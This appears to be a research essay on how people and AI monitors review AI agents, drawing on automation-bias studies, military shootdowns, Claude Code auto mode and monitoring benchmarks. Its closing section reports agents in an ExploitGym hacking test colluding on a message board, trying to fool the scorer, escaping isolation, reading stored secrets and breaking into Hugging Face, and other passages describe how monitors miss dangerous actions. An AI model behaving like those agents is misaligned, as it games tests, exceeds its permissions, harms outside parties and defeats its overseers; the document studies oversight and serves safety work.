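*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) notes that earlier reviews estimated that automation stops helping people and starts to interfere when its reliability falls below about 70%. Monfort doubted that this figure applies directly to identifying vehicles on a battlefield, because it was an average over very different tasks. It is an even poorer guide for developers whose monitors look for rare targets. If one agent run in 10,000 is rogue, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% reliable but useless.

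Wang and colleagues gave people information about the aid. Another approach is to give people feedback meant to adjust their trust. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that such feedback did not make people more accurate in deciding when to use automated advice. Making the aid more transparent helped, but adding the feedback brought no further benefit. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which people did better once they learned a fact about the aid that they had been missing.

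Surveys that ask reviewers how much they trust a monitor may also mislead developers. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2026) found a gap between how much aviators said they trusted automation and how they used it. Heavier workloads made them comply with it more. A reviewer might therefore approve a monitor's verdicts more readily on a busy day without trusting it any more. The number of alerts reviewers overturn, and whether they were right to, is better evidence than their survey answers.

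### Separate figures for "flagged" and "clear"

The experiments support telling people who read an AI monitor's verdicts how reliable each verdict is separately. The table lists these reliabilities for StepShield's GPT-4.1-mini monitor, based on its error rates on the main test and on the larger, harder set of runs.

| Test and base rate | Overall accuracy | Alerts that are correct | "Clear" verdicts that are wrong |
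|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 1% rogue | 94% | 15% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Main test, 0.1% rogue | 94% | 1.7% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Larger set, 1% rogue | 64% | 1.7% | 1 in 170 |

A reviewer told only that the monitor was "94% accurate" might reasonably expect about 94% of its alerts to be correct, when the true figure could be 15% or 1.7%. The reviewer might shut down harmless agents, or, after opening a dozen false alarms, decide that the monitor was broken and stop reading its alerts. Someone told in advance that one alert in seven was real would have less reason to do either. The students Dzindolet and colleagues tested had no such figure when they stopped relying on reliable aids.

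An AI monitor's "clear" verdict deserves the kind of caution that "unknown" does from a rifle's identification aid. "Clear" means the monitor found nothing, which also happens when a rogue agent has done something the monitor does not recognise. When rogue agents are rare, nearly all "clear" verdicts will be correct however poor the monitor is, so a reviewer can go a long time without seeing any reason to doubt them.

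How far these experiments apply to reviewing AI agents is less certain. They usually had a couple of dozen participants, most of whom were playing a game. In Bryant and Smith's checkpoint task, every path had one friend and one enemy, so half the targets were hostile and participants constantly practised on both. A reviewer may see a real rogue agent only a few times a year. But reviewers can often read the whole run before deciding, which is easier than judging a figure walking past, as the participants had to.

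The biggest difference is that the experimenters knew how reliable their aids were, because they had set the reliability themselves. A developer has to estimate it, and the estimate may not hold for the next model or, as in the last row of the table, for a different set of runs. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people need to keep readjusting their trust as an AI system's performance fluctuates. To do that, they need up-to-date reliability figures, and a warning that the old ones may no longer hold is a poor substitute. Bryant and Smith's participants shot as many friends when they knew that their map was ten seconds out of date as when they didn't know.

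## Why do people approve a machine's wrong judgement and ignore its right ones?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated judgement instead of checking the evidence, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt, as the Patriot crew did when their display showed a Tornado as a missile and they fired at it. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that people made both errors when decision aids were imperfect. They also found that people watch a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and novices, and simple practice does not prevent it.

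### Following the prompt, missing the gauge

Psychologist Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes the set-up. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

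Over 100 events, the aid gave no instruction on six and a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events where it gave no instruction, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

Even so, the aid improved the students' overall score. The table gives the average number of correct responses; the last figure in the third row follows from the others by subtraction.

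| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students got about 11 responses right that they would otherwise have got wrong, and about 6 wrong that they would otherwise have got right. If they had followed the aid just as readily when it failed more often, the net gain would have disappeared once it was wrong on about a fifth of events. The total number of correct responses also weights every event equally, so an aid could raise it and still do harm by getting the serious events wrong.

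The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Students with the aid also followed the target no more accurately than students without it, so they did not use the attention they saved to do that task better. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that calling such errors "over-reliance" can hide their causes and lead to remedies that don't address them.

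Skitka's next experiment supports this. She tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Telling them that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Adding a second crew member did not help either, though the co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve. Only explaining the two errors and how to avoid them helped. Students given this explanation followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

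Professional pilots made errors of commission too. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to justify it.

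### Who follows an AI's identification?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friend or foe. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

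How often people switched their answers after AI advice depended on their background in AI, measured by a score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. In the fitted model, people with the lowest scores switched 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

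But switching was sometimes the right choice, because about half of the advice was correct. Participants had identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The 16% figure also applies to very few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale that reached 0.86. The participants who did badly in practice provide better evidence that knowledge helps. Among them, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

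Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% and 18%.

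Cadets also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, whereas the adviser's level of testing made little difference to the public. The cadets' military training may explain this, but so may their three more years of exposure to AI, since the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure probably includes many people who rejected nothing. If it is accurate, people ignore correct advice far more often than they follow wrong advice. For the cadets, the figure is based on 516 trials. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would have produced only about 524 trials with any AI advice. The 516 therefore seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer.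 A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

The "cry wolf" effect is a better-known explanation for why people ignore a machine when it is right. After many false alarms, people respond slowly to a true one, or not at all. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites earlier experiments that tend to support this explanation, in which people complied less with an alert the more often it was false.

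Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the cry-wolf effect among working air traffic controllers. They examined radar records around 497 alerts at five facilities. Each alert warned a controller that two aircraft might come too close, and 47% of the alerts were false. If false alarms dulled controllers' responses, controllers at facilities with more false alarms should have ignored or responded late to more true alerts. Wickens and colleagues found no such pattern and concluded that "cry-wolf appeared to be absent". Controllers had often acted before the alert came.

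That is good news for air traffic control, but less so for AI monitoring. A controller who has already spotted a conflict on the radar doesn't need the alert, so distrusting it would barely affect the response. A reviewer, however, often learns about a suspicious run only from the monitor. The controllers' alerts were also correct 53% of the time, much more often than a reviewer can expect when rogue agents are rare. Finally, a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a modest effect.

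Some air traffic systems do much worse. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts that a West African system produced over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, a precision of 0.6%. The finding from the five facilities is little reassurance about alarms like these.

Paying less attention to such alerts is partly sensible, but when a miss would do enough harm, even an alert with a precision of 0.2% can be worth reading, as the earlier example showed. A reviewer who has stopped opening alerts also won't notice when one is much stronger than the rest.

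### Rare targets are easy to miss

Even a reviewer who opens every case may miss the one that matters. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed that people searching images miss a much larger share of targets when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce.

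The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Regularly finding common items did not keep players from missing rare ones. By the same logic, a reviewer who often sees agents misreport their work could still overlook rarer sabotage.

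Early research attributed the effect to a shift in threshold, in which people who rarely see a target become more willing to answer that there isn't one. Later eye-tracking studies found that searchers often never looked directly at the targets they missed, and were also more likely to dismiss a rare target when they did look at it.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose a simpler cause. Sixty people searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in half of the displays for one group and a tenth for the other. After one in four displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of the analyses. The evidence depends on people's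 own reports during a very dull task, and the researchers could not control whose mind wandered. If they are right, urging reviewers to be more suspicious will do little to help those whose attention has drifted.

A monitor can partly offset the effect by raising the share of targets among the cases people review. If 1% of runs contained a rogue agent, a reviewer who read only the runs that StepShield's GPT-4.1-mini monitor flagged would see a rogue agent in about one of every seven.

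### Approving an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, so users have to spot a rare dangerous one in a long series. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts. Anthropic feared that users had stopped paying close attention.

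Auto mode replaces many of the prompts with an AI monitor that checks an action before it happens. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. For most other actions, a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it and makes the final decision.

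Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, where the agent went beyond what its user had authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

| | False alarms | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
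| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step cuts false alarms to about a twentieth but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. With 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

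Auto mode's figures are much worse on harder cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. Some of the missed actions never went to the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did check. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the scenarios were harder than ordinary work and another Claude model did much of the labelling, with some human checks.

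In March, Anthropic cautioned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. It then tested how carefully people usually review commands, in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

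The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so they would have added almost nothing as a second check. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The low-prevalence effect would predict this decline, but boredom or haste could also cause it. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would have needed some sessions in which dangerous commands were common.

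These testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, and people may well be more careful with their own projects. But Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

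### What does a 97% approval rate show?

By August, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. The figure could equally mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. Let *p* be the share of requests that a user ought to refuse, *d* the share of those that the user does refuse, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the user refuses anyway:

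share refused = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If 3% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse 3% of them all. Now suppose only one request in 1,000 was dangerous. A careless reviewer who caught 14% of the dangerous requests would still refuse about 3% overall if they also turned down 3% of the harmless ones for other reasons, such as wanting the job done differently. A perfect reviewer in this second case would approve 99.9% of requests, a higher share than the real users did.

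Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which shows that they are willing to refuse. But people can dislike a plan for many reasons, while a routine command gives them little to object to. The study with swapped prompts is much stronger evidence of inattention, because the testers should have refused every command and they approved 86% of them.

Many developers who are careful about other things also pay little attention to approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Some of this may be sensible, since many actions carry little risk. But deleting data or reading a password file may leave no trace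 in the finished code, so reviewing the code would not reveal it. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, much as the pilots shut down the engine despite knowing that one fire warning was not enough.

Auto mode removes most of the chances to approve a bad request by mistake. But users then have to watch, without prompts, for dangerous actions that the classifier misses, and Skitka's students were poor at noticing what their aid had not flagged. Some users do seem to keep watching. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than others did, but also interrupted the agent more often.

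## What does time pressure do to detection and review?

An alert is useful only if somebody can act on it before the damage is done. The crews in the shootdowns had between a few seconds and a few minutes to decide. They couldn't settle every doubt in that time, but the Vincennes crew had enough time for the most important check. AI agents can act faster than a reviewer can read, so developers have to decide how much checking to do before an action, during a run and afterwards.

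### How long did each crew have?

The Vincennes case has the best timings because the ship's tapes recorded the events. According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, 7 minutes and 5 seconds passed between the ship's first detection of Flight 655 and the decision to fire. Captain Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision, but gunboats and a fouled gun took up most of his attention. General Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. The aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute and would soon be too close for Rogers to use his missiles.

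The first report that the aircraft was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. That was too little time to identify the aircraft, but the air-warfare adviser could have looked at the console in front of him, which showed it climbing. Admiral Crowe thought it impossible to double-check every piece of data in a battle, but he still wanted the adviser to confirm a report that changed the assessment of the aircraft just as the captain was about to fire. A crew with 20 seconds can make one check, so it should check the fact most likely to change the decision.

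The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to act according to the Ministry of Defence, or less than ten seconds according to Hawley. The Gettysburg made both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., according to Air Force Times, but press accounts omit how long the crew had tracked the jets as threats. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Navy shoots down its own fighter jet amid fresh airstrikes* reported that Houthi fire had given sailors in the area just seconds to decide. The investigation still found the captain's decision wrong given all the information available to him, according to TWZ.

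| Shootdown | Time to decide | Check that might have exposed the error | What the crew could not find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | Under a minute | Altitude on the adviser's console | Type of aircraft, which Aegis could not identify |
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute, or under ten seconds | Waiting for the track to change | Any Mode 1 reply |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Seconds | Speed of the track | Whether interference had created the track |
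| F/A-18, 2024 | Unknown | Condition of the ship's IFF, before the watch began | Which replies the faulty IFF had missed |

The best evidence that extra time helps comes from 2003, when the second F/A-18 survived because a more distant battery had time to examine the flight data. This is a single case and rests on unnamed sources.

A hurried reviewer also has good reason to stay closer to the monitor's verdict, because haste weakens the reviewer's evidence but not the monitor's. Suppose that after an alert, the odds that an agent is rogue are 1 to 6. A reviewer who reads the whole run and finds nothing wrong might cut those odds by a factor of 20, to 1 to 120. One who skims it for ten seconds and finds nothing wrong might only halve them, to 1 to 12. Having weaker evidence of their own may partly explain why the aviators Ranes and colleagues studied complied with automation more when they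 were busier. But a colleague may mistake the hurried reviewer's agreement with the monitor for an independent check.

### What the Navy learned after Vincennes

Crist suggested that the Navy study how stress affects the people who run complex warships, which led to the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports the mistakes experienced officers made in simulated missions with many ambiguous contacts and little time. The officers mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one track's past behaviour to another. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned later.

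The Vincennes crew may have made all of these errors. Morrison and colleagues attribute the confusion between tracks to the limits of short-term memory, which suggests that someone could misreport an altitude without being convinced that an attack was under way. They give no error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The designers' remedy was a display that left officers with less to remember. It plotted each aircraft's past height and distance, and an arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, much like the indicator Matt Jaffe had requested in the 1970s. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current identification, along with the assumptions behind it. The designers deliberately left the decision to the officers.

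Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of the display, each running two scenarios with it and two without. With it, they identified more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, and more often took defensive action in time. Late in the scenarios, the display made no difference to how many they identified, perhaps because the threats had become obvious by then. The officers also rated the display highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but the published results don't include a count of such attacks.

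The programme also developed training. Johnston, Paris and Smith (1999) reported in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that the training and the display had each improved performance under stress. A test of the two together was still under way. The course for that test took about five and a half hours, and part of it drew on *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998).

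Instructors replayed each simulated mission and paused it where time was shortest. At one such point, the rules of engagement required a crew to verify that an inbound aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, but in the Persian Gulf a hostile aircraft could often fire from inside that airspace. Thinking faster would not have resolved this conflict, so the instructors had crews plan in advance how to handle it.

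### The dangerous middle ground

After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who recounts the question, doubts that anyone can do this reliably. People who supervise a machine lose track of the situation, so they are slow to notice a problem and take control. But they are still needed, because the machine handles unusual cases badly. Hawley borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" to describe this position between manual control and fully reliable automation.

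Hawley does not conclude that people should approve every launch. When many ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who insist on checking each one can be overwhelmed. If 12 missiles arrive within a minute and each check takes 15 seconds, a single operator can check only four of them in that time. Hawley counts this as a failure too, because the operators trust the automation too little and don't give it enough freedom to respond to the attack.

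His argument is strongest when the base rate is high, because an automatic system then makes few mistakes for each missile it stops. Patriot crews in 2003 also had little time, but they had few missiles to stop. A short deadline makes human review harder but doesn't make the machine's classification more likely to be right.

AI monitoring usually resembles Iraq in 2003 more than a mass missile attack, because most agents are harmless. Letting the monitor shut down every agent it flags would therefore mostly stop legitimate work. But if the monitor does nothing while a reviewer spends ten minutes reading an alert, a rogue agent that acts every five seconds can take another 120 potentially harmful actions.

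### Stopping early or knowing enough

The earlier a monitor stops an agent, the more harm it can prevent, but the less evidence it has. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests how well monitors predict misconduct before it happens. It has 1,000 short action sequences set in academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life, half of which end in an unethical act. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. In one example, an agent publishes admissions criteria, revises their weights and discusses how well applicants fit particular professors. Each step looks legitimate, but together they prepare for rigging the selection.

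The main score, F1, combines precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

People averaged 0.91, although the researchers had removed annotators who scored below 0.3. GPT-5.4 scored 0.82 and Google's Gemma3-27B 0.84. Half the sequences are bad, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.67, and 13 of the 19 model set-ups did no better than that. Scores generally rose as monitors saw more of the steps leading up to the act.

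The researchers also calculated precision for when 8% of sequences are unethical. The table gives some of their results. "Reasoning" means the model thought the case through in text before answering.

| Monitor | Miss rate | Precision at an 8% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% |
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 44.5% | 82.8% |
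| Qwen3-30B | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 52.3% | 87.8% |

They set a standard they considered lenient: a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%. No model met both requirements, though Qwen3-30B without reasoning came close.

The 8% figure is a high estimate of how often agents misbehave. The researchers had no figure for misconduct by agents, so they used the approximate share of chatbot requests that are malicious. GPT-5.4's precision would probably fall below 100% if misconduct were much rarer. Even if it raised no false alarms on 500 harmless sequences, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, if one run in 10,000 were rogue, only about one alert in 90 would be correct.

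Giving a monitor longer to think is a poor substitute for letting it see more of the run. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B less likely to flag an agent, which raised both its precision and its miss rate. Adding a reasoning step to Anthropic's auto mode produced the same trade-off. For Qwen3-30B, reasoning nearly doubled the miss rate with no gain in precision. When another model classified the reasoning behind the misses, the main faults were trusting official-looking procedures and judging steps one at a time.

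These sequences have only five to ten steps, and a language model wrote them. A real agent may take hundreds of steps, which could give a monitor more warning but also more chances to raise a false alarm.

### How false alarms add up over a run

A monitor that checks every step can have a tiny false-alarm rate per check and still interrupt many harmless runs. If each check has a false-alarm chance *f*, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is:

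1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless steps, a run of 200 harmless steps has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). To keep that chance at 1%, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless step in 20,000.

Real checks are rarely independent. If a monitor wrongly treats a harmless file name as suspicious, it may flag every step that mentions the name, so false alarms will be concentrated in fewer runs than if the checks were independent. Repeated checks also help detection. A monitor with an independent 50% chance of catching each of five bad steps will catch at least one of them 97% of the time. But if it misses the first because it doesn't recognise the trick, it will probably miss the others too.

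*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) counts false alarms per run, so it doesn't need to assume independence. Another model gives each step a safety score, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold. A safe run counts as one false alarm whether one score or fifty fall below the threshold.

To choose the threshold, the developer takes *n* runs already known to be safe and counts the number, *k*, that would trigger an alarm. The developer then picks the highest threshold that satisfies:

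(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ the chosen false-alarm rate

With 199 safe runs and a chosen rate of 5%, at most nine runs may trigger an alarm. The calculation adds one to both the number of alarms and the number of runs, to allow for the chance that the sample was unusually easy. The method keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average across the samples the developer might have drawn. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen level of confidence, but it sets a more cautious threshold and usually needs more runs.

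Even if no safe run triggers an alarm, the left side of the formula is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), so a false-alarm limit of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 known safe runs. Schirmer and colleagues tested much looser limits, of 5% and above. Their guarantee also requires the test runs to resemble those the monitor will check in use, so a new model, or the same model on longer jobs, could invalidate the guarantee.

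The method was tested on maths solutions and chatbot conversations, not on agents. Among the wrong maths solutions it caught, it flagged the error about halfway through on average. More complex monitors showed the same trade-off between stopping early and having enough evidence. They weighed evidence from successive steps, raised the alarm later and, in some settings, caught more errors.

### Blocking, pausing or reviewing later

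Schirmer and colleagues suggest that an alarm could halt the model, trigger a stronger checker, or send the case to a person. When the model is an agent, the effect of each response depends on when the check happens.

| Response | What it delays | Harm it can still prevent | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block before an action | Every action that needs a check | The action itself and everything after it | Steps so far and the proposed action |
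| Pause during a run | Flagged runs only | Whatever the agent has not yet done | Steps so far and their results |
| Review afterwards | Nothing in that run | Lasting or repeated harm | The whole run |

Of the three, only blocking can stop a single irreversible action, such as sending a secret outside the company. But it also slows harmless work. If each check takes two seconds, a run of 200 actions takes almost seven minutes longer. A monitor that checks actions while the agent keeps working, and pauses 1% of runs for half an hour each, adds an average of 18 seconds per run.

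Pausing works best against harm that builds up. A pause halfway through a run prevents half the damage if the agent does it evenly throughout, but none if the agent did it all in its first action. Reviewing afterwards is too late to prevent either kind of damage, but the reviewer can see how the steps fit together, restore deleted files and stop the next agent from doing the same thing. It is also the best chance of catching a scheme like the rigged admissions, where no single step looks wrong.

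A developer can combine the three by blocking only irreversible actions, pausing on moderate suspicion and reviewing a wider set of runs later. A pause is less disruptive than a shutdown, so weaker evidence can justify it. But the monitor has to be able to give intermediate ratings. *PreAct-Bench* compared likelihood ratings from people and models and found that people used the whole scale, while most models' ratings, including GPT-5.4's, clustered at the extremes. If a monitor's ratings are nearly always extreme, the developer has little basis for choosing a pause over a shutdown.

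A pause also achieves little unless someone uses it to check. Commanders had put Patriot launchers on standby to allow a second look, but on 2 April 2003 a single order ended the standby before anyone had checked. A reviewer with a long queue could similarly release a paused agent with one click, without reading the run. Leaving the agent paused can also do harm, for instance if the monitor stopped it halfway through moving a database.

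## How have AI monitors and their reviewers misjudged AI agents so far?

A reviewer can also investigate an alert, find its cause and still let a rogue agent continue. OpenAI's staff did this in June 2026, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. AI models have made similar mistakes when judging agents, often by believing an agent's account of what it did. Security software has made the opposite mistake, blocking ordinary coding agents that behaved like attackers.

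### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in an environment meant to isolate agents from the internet and each other. Some tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and began leaving messages for each other on an internal software server.

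METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

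OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool reported a scan of the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

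Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded and crashed the server. The next day, an alert prompted an investigation, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

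Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had told the police about the break-in before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alert about a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems finally led the company to its link with the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents in those systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. While investigating on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack and that the name of OpenAI's server appeared in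 Hugging Face's records. Each company had held part of the evidence for days, much as the E-3 and the Patriot battery had each tracked the same F/A-18 without matching their tracks.

### Why did the run continue after the June alert?

The monitoring tool's alert on 27 June was correct, and the responders who investigated it found the cause. Staff then mistakenly decided that what they had found was acceptable.

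OpenAI has not explained that decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the company's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The test may have given the responders an innocent explanation for what they saw. Agents taking a hacking test will do things that look like hacking, so a network scan is weak evidence that they have gone rogue. The F-15 pilots over Iraq had the reverse problem, because they thought any helicopter in that area was probably hostile. But the responders also had evidence that the agents were running a message board together, which an agent that keeps to the rules of an isolated test has no reason to do.

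Staff may also have underestimated the harm. Suppose that stopping the run would have wasted $50,000 of work and that an escape would do $10 million of damage. By the formula used for the Vincennes, stopping is the better choice if the chance of an escape is above 50,000 ÷ 10,050,000, or about 0.5%. Someone who thought the worst outcome was a spoiled test, also worth $50,000, would stop the run only if the chance of trouble was above 50%. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of its kind, so its staff had no earlier example like the USS Stark to remind them how much damage a miss could do.

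The release schedule may have made stopping seem harder to justify. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had warned executives about inadequate security months earlier. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. It is unknown whether this pressure reached the on-call staff.

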